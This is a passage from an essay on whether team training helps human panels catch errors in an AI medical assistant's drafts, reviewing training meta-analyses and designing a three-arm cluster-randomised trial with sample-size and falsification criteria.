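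The benefit depended little on who took part or which training strategy a course used, except that courses with feedback were less effective. This seems to contradict the experiments on rater training, in which feedback helped. But people weren't randomly assigned to get feedback, and the courses that included it may have differed in other ways, such as by teaching harder skills. The result is therefore a poor reason to stop telling reviewers which planted errors they missed.

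In aviation, there is less evidence at the higher levels. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (2008) combined studies of flight crew training and found that participants rated it about 4 out of 5, and that it had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. The analysis did not go beyond behaviour to accidents, which are so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of flights to show a difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) went one level further in acute care by including clinical outcomes, and identified biases in the research.

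The same difficulty affects claims about deaths in hospitals. *Team training can reduce patient mortality*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 23,018 participants, which found that team training could cut mortality by 15% and medical errors by 19%. *Team training can reduce patient mortality 13 percent*, in Infection Control Today, gives 13% and 18% for the same numbers of studies and participants. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to treat either set of percentages as precise. Precise estimates require large trials. If 2% of patients on a ward die and training reduces this by 15%, to 1.7%, a trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even before accounting for patients on the same ward sharing staff.

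We can also check the size of the benefit by multiplying training's effect on teamwork by the correlation between teamwork and performance. Schmutz, Meier and Manser (2019), in *How effective is teamwork really?*, found a correlation of 0.28 between teamwork and clinical performance in 31 articles covering 1,390 teams. If training raises teamwork by 0.55 standard deviations, and the correlation is entirely causal, performance should rise by 0.28 × 0.55 = 0.15 standard deviations. That is about a quarter of the 0.58 that McEwan and colleagues found by looking at performance directly.

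The gap has several possible explanations. Imprecise measures of teamwork weaken the correlation, so the true link may be stronger than 0.28. Training may also improve performance in ways that a teamwork score misses, such as making people pay more attention to the task. And 25 of the 45 performance results came from laboratory experiments, whose tasks may respond more to coordination than a patient's illness does. If that is the main reason, a hospital should expect less than 0.58, though no available trial shows how much less.

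Newer studies have not settled the matter either. *Impact of team composition on learning outcomes* (2025), a systematic review of simulation training for health professionals and students, covered research from 2011 to July 2023. It assessed each study's risk of bias, which McEwan and colleagues did not do, and found the studies too different to combine into one number.

### Why AI review may be harder to improve

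Review panels seldom see an error, unlike most of the teams in these trials. In a simulator, something goes wrong every few minutes. If 2% of drafts are dangerous, a panel that reviews 1,000 drafts sees 20 dangerous ones. Training that raised the panel's detection rate from 45% to 54% would stop about two more of them. If the training also made reviewers a little more nervous, so that they held another 1% of the 980 sound drafts, it would cause about ten more unnecessary delays. If releasing a dangerous draft is four times as bad as holding a sound one, the training would do slightly more harm than good, but most trials would report it as a success.

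A fluent draft also gives a team fewer signs of a problem than a simulator does. When an engine fails in a simulator, a gauge moves and an alarm sounds, and the crew has to coordinate its response. Nothing similar alerts reviewers to a wrong dose in a well-written paragraph. Better hand-offs can only help once somebody has noticed a problem. Courses on coordination could therefore help a lot if panels notice errors and fail to pass them on, as in the earlier example of a panel with 20 planted errors, but they will do little if panels mostly fail to notice errors.

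Aircraft also change slowly, whereas a developer can replace the medical assistant's model overnight. A trained panel may know that the old model misreads laboratory values in an unusual format, and always check them. If the new model reads them correctly but leaves out drug interactions, the panel will spend its time on a fault that no longer exists. General habits, such as asking who has opened the chart, should still help with the new model. It's not clear how much of what people learn on a course consists of such habits.

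Researchers can score a trial of team training only when they know the right answers, and nobody knows the right answers for the panel's hardest drafts. Good results on known cases give some reason for optimism about these drafts, but can't show that trained panels judge them better.

### What has been tested with AI outputs

No published trial appears to have trained groups to review AI outputs together and compared them with groups that had no such training, though several studies come close.

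| Study | Did people work together? | Did they judge a modern AI model's output? | Did the study compare training with no training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka's flight simulation | Half worked in pairs | No, a simple automated aid | It compared kinds of training |
| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | Yes, a recommendation | No, it tested a devil's advocate |
| Recchia and colleagues | No | Yes, answers by GPT-4 | No, it tested written guidance |
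| Carro and colleagues | Some discussed in groups | Yes, debates between models | No |
| Joint tests by government institutes | Some cross-checked each other | Yes, responses and agents' actions | No, every annotator had the guide |

Whether training helps groups review an AI model's answers is therefore still an open question, and it would not be especially difficult to test.

### A trial with three groups

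Suppose several hospitals and developers form panels of four, adding a pharmacist to the engineer, physician and evaluator. All the panels take a short test. A computer then randomly assigns each whole panel to team training, individual training or no training.

In the team training group, each panel spends six hours together working through practice drafts. The reviewers agree who checks what, share facts before giving verdicts, practise passing on warnings and debrief after each case. Reviewers in the individual training group spend six hours on the same drafts with the same feedback, but they work alone and use the time saved on coordination to practise finding errors. The panels without training take the course after the trial, which should discourage them from dropping out.

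Most trials of team training leave out a group whose members train individually. The trained teams have usually had more hours, attention and practice with the task than the teams they are compared with. A hospital with six hours for training needs to know whether reviewers gain more from practising together than from improving their reviewing skills separately, and only a comparison of team training with individual training can show this.

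Researchers have to assign whole panels to training because a panel can't practise hand-offs with half its members absent. Assigning whole panels also prevents a trained physician from teaching her untrained colleagues during the test. Nobody should serve on two panels.

After the training, each panel reviews 60 drafts it hasn't seen, 20 of which contain a planted error. The errors should be as varied as those recommended earlier for practice drafts. The people who write the test drafts should not design the course, because the course may then be tailored to the test. Before and after the panel discusses a draft, each reviewer privately records the probability that it is dangerous. The panel then releases or holds the draft.

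The researchers can measure most of the important outcomes from these records. A miss is a draft with a planted error that the panel releases, and a false alarm is a sound draft that it holds. The private probabilities show how well calibrated the reviewers are and how closely they agreed before discussion. Review time should include time spent waiting for answers to questions, because the patient is waiting then too.

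Reviewers will be more alert in a test where a third of the drafts contain errors than in a normal week. The trial therefore also needs a long, dull part, with perhaps 100 drafts and only two errors. Two errors are too few to judge a single panel, but a group of 60 panels would face 120 in total.

The panels return for another test after three months, when the developer has updated the model. Half of the new drafts come from the old version and half from the updated one. If the trained panels no longer outperform the untrained panels on the old model's drafts, they have forgotten what they learned. If they still do better on those drafts but not on the updated model's, what they learned was specific to the old model. Comparing the untrained panels' results on the two sets shows whether the updated model's errors are simply harder to find.

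### How many panels the trial needs

Reviewers on the same panel tend to get similar scores, because they hear the same arguments and influence one another. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the variation in scores that lies between panels. Since colleagues' scores overlap, four reviewers on one panel provide less information than four reviewers on four panels. For panels of m people, the number of reviewers has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

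1 + (m − 1)ρ

With four people to a panel and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, this is

1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9

The trial therefore needs nearly twice as many reviewers as one that assigns people individually. The expression is the same as the bracketed term in the earlier formula for correlated errors.

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in reviewers' individual scores, such as Brier scores, at the 5% significance level. If they assigned reviewers individually, they would need 63 independent people in each group, or 189 across the three groups. If they assigned panels of four, they would need 1.9 times as many, which is about 120 people or 30 panels per group. The three groups together would then need 90 panels, or 360 reviewers.

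If the researchers assigned panels but analysed the reviewers as if they were independent, their standard errors would be too small by a factor of about 1.4 (√1.9). A trial of a useless course would then have about a 16% chance of producing a significant result, instead of 5%.

McEwan and colleagues found an effect of roughly half a standard deviation for training compared with no training. The difference between team training and equally long individual training is likely to be smaller. The trial would need 83 panels in each group, or almost 1,000 reviewers altogether, to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

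Joint decisions need a separate sample-size calculation because a panel of four makes one decision about each draft and so gets only one score for misses. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation between panels, the trial needs 63 panels in each group, or 756 reviewers in total. This is the more important number because the patient receives whatever the panel decides.

Few hospitals could spare 189 physicians for a trial. Researchers can reduce the number needed by using the test before the training to adjust for differences that existed from the start. If its scores correlate at 0.6 with the later scores, the required number of panels falls by 36%, to about 41 in each group. Dropping the untrained group would cut the remaining number of panels by a third and keep the comparison between the two courses, which a hospital with a fixed training budget needs most. But researchers then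 couldn't rule out that both courses are useless.

The intraclass correlation of 0.3 is also an assumption. The design effect would be 1.3 if the correlation were 0.1, and 2.5 if it were 0.5. Team training may make colleagues' scores more alike, so planning for the lowest value would be unwise. A pilot with about 20 panels would give a rough estimate of the correlation.

### Results that would count against team training

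The researchers should write down beforehand which results would change their minds. Otherwise, supporters of team training can always point to something that improved, such as confidence or satisfaction.

The clearest evidence against joint training would be that panels trained together miss as many planted errors as panels whose members trained alone. A nonsignificant difference doesn't establish this. Suppose the hospitals decide in advance that joint training is worthwhile only if panels trained together catch at least 6 percentage points more errors. With 63 panels in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 5 points in either direction. An observed difference of zero would therefore rule out a worthwhile gain, but a gain of 3 points would leave the question open.

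If both trained groups beat the untrained one by the same amount, the training works but training together adds nothing. Hospitals could then let reviewers take the course separately, when they have time.

It would be a bad sign if reviewers agreed more but missed no fewer errors, as happened with the panel that adopted the engineer's rule. Missing fewer errors wouldn't be enough either if false alarms rose so much that patients were worse off, given the agreed weights for misses and false alarms and how often errors really occur.

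If the benefit lasted only until the next model update, the result would be harder to judge. The course would have worked, but the hospital would have to repeat it for every new version. Whether the hospital could afford that depends mostly on how often the developer changes the model, which the hospital usually doesn't control. The hospital could ask the developer for advance notice of each update and a sample of the new version's errors, and train the panel on those errors before the new version's first draft arrives.
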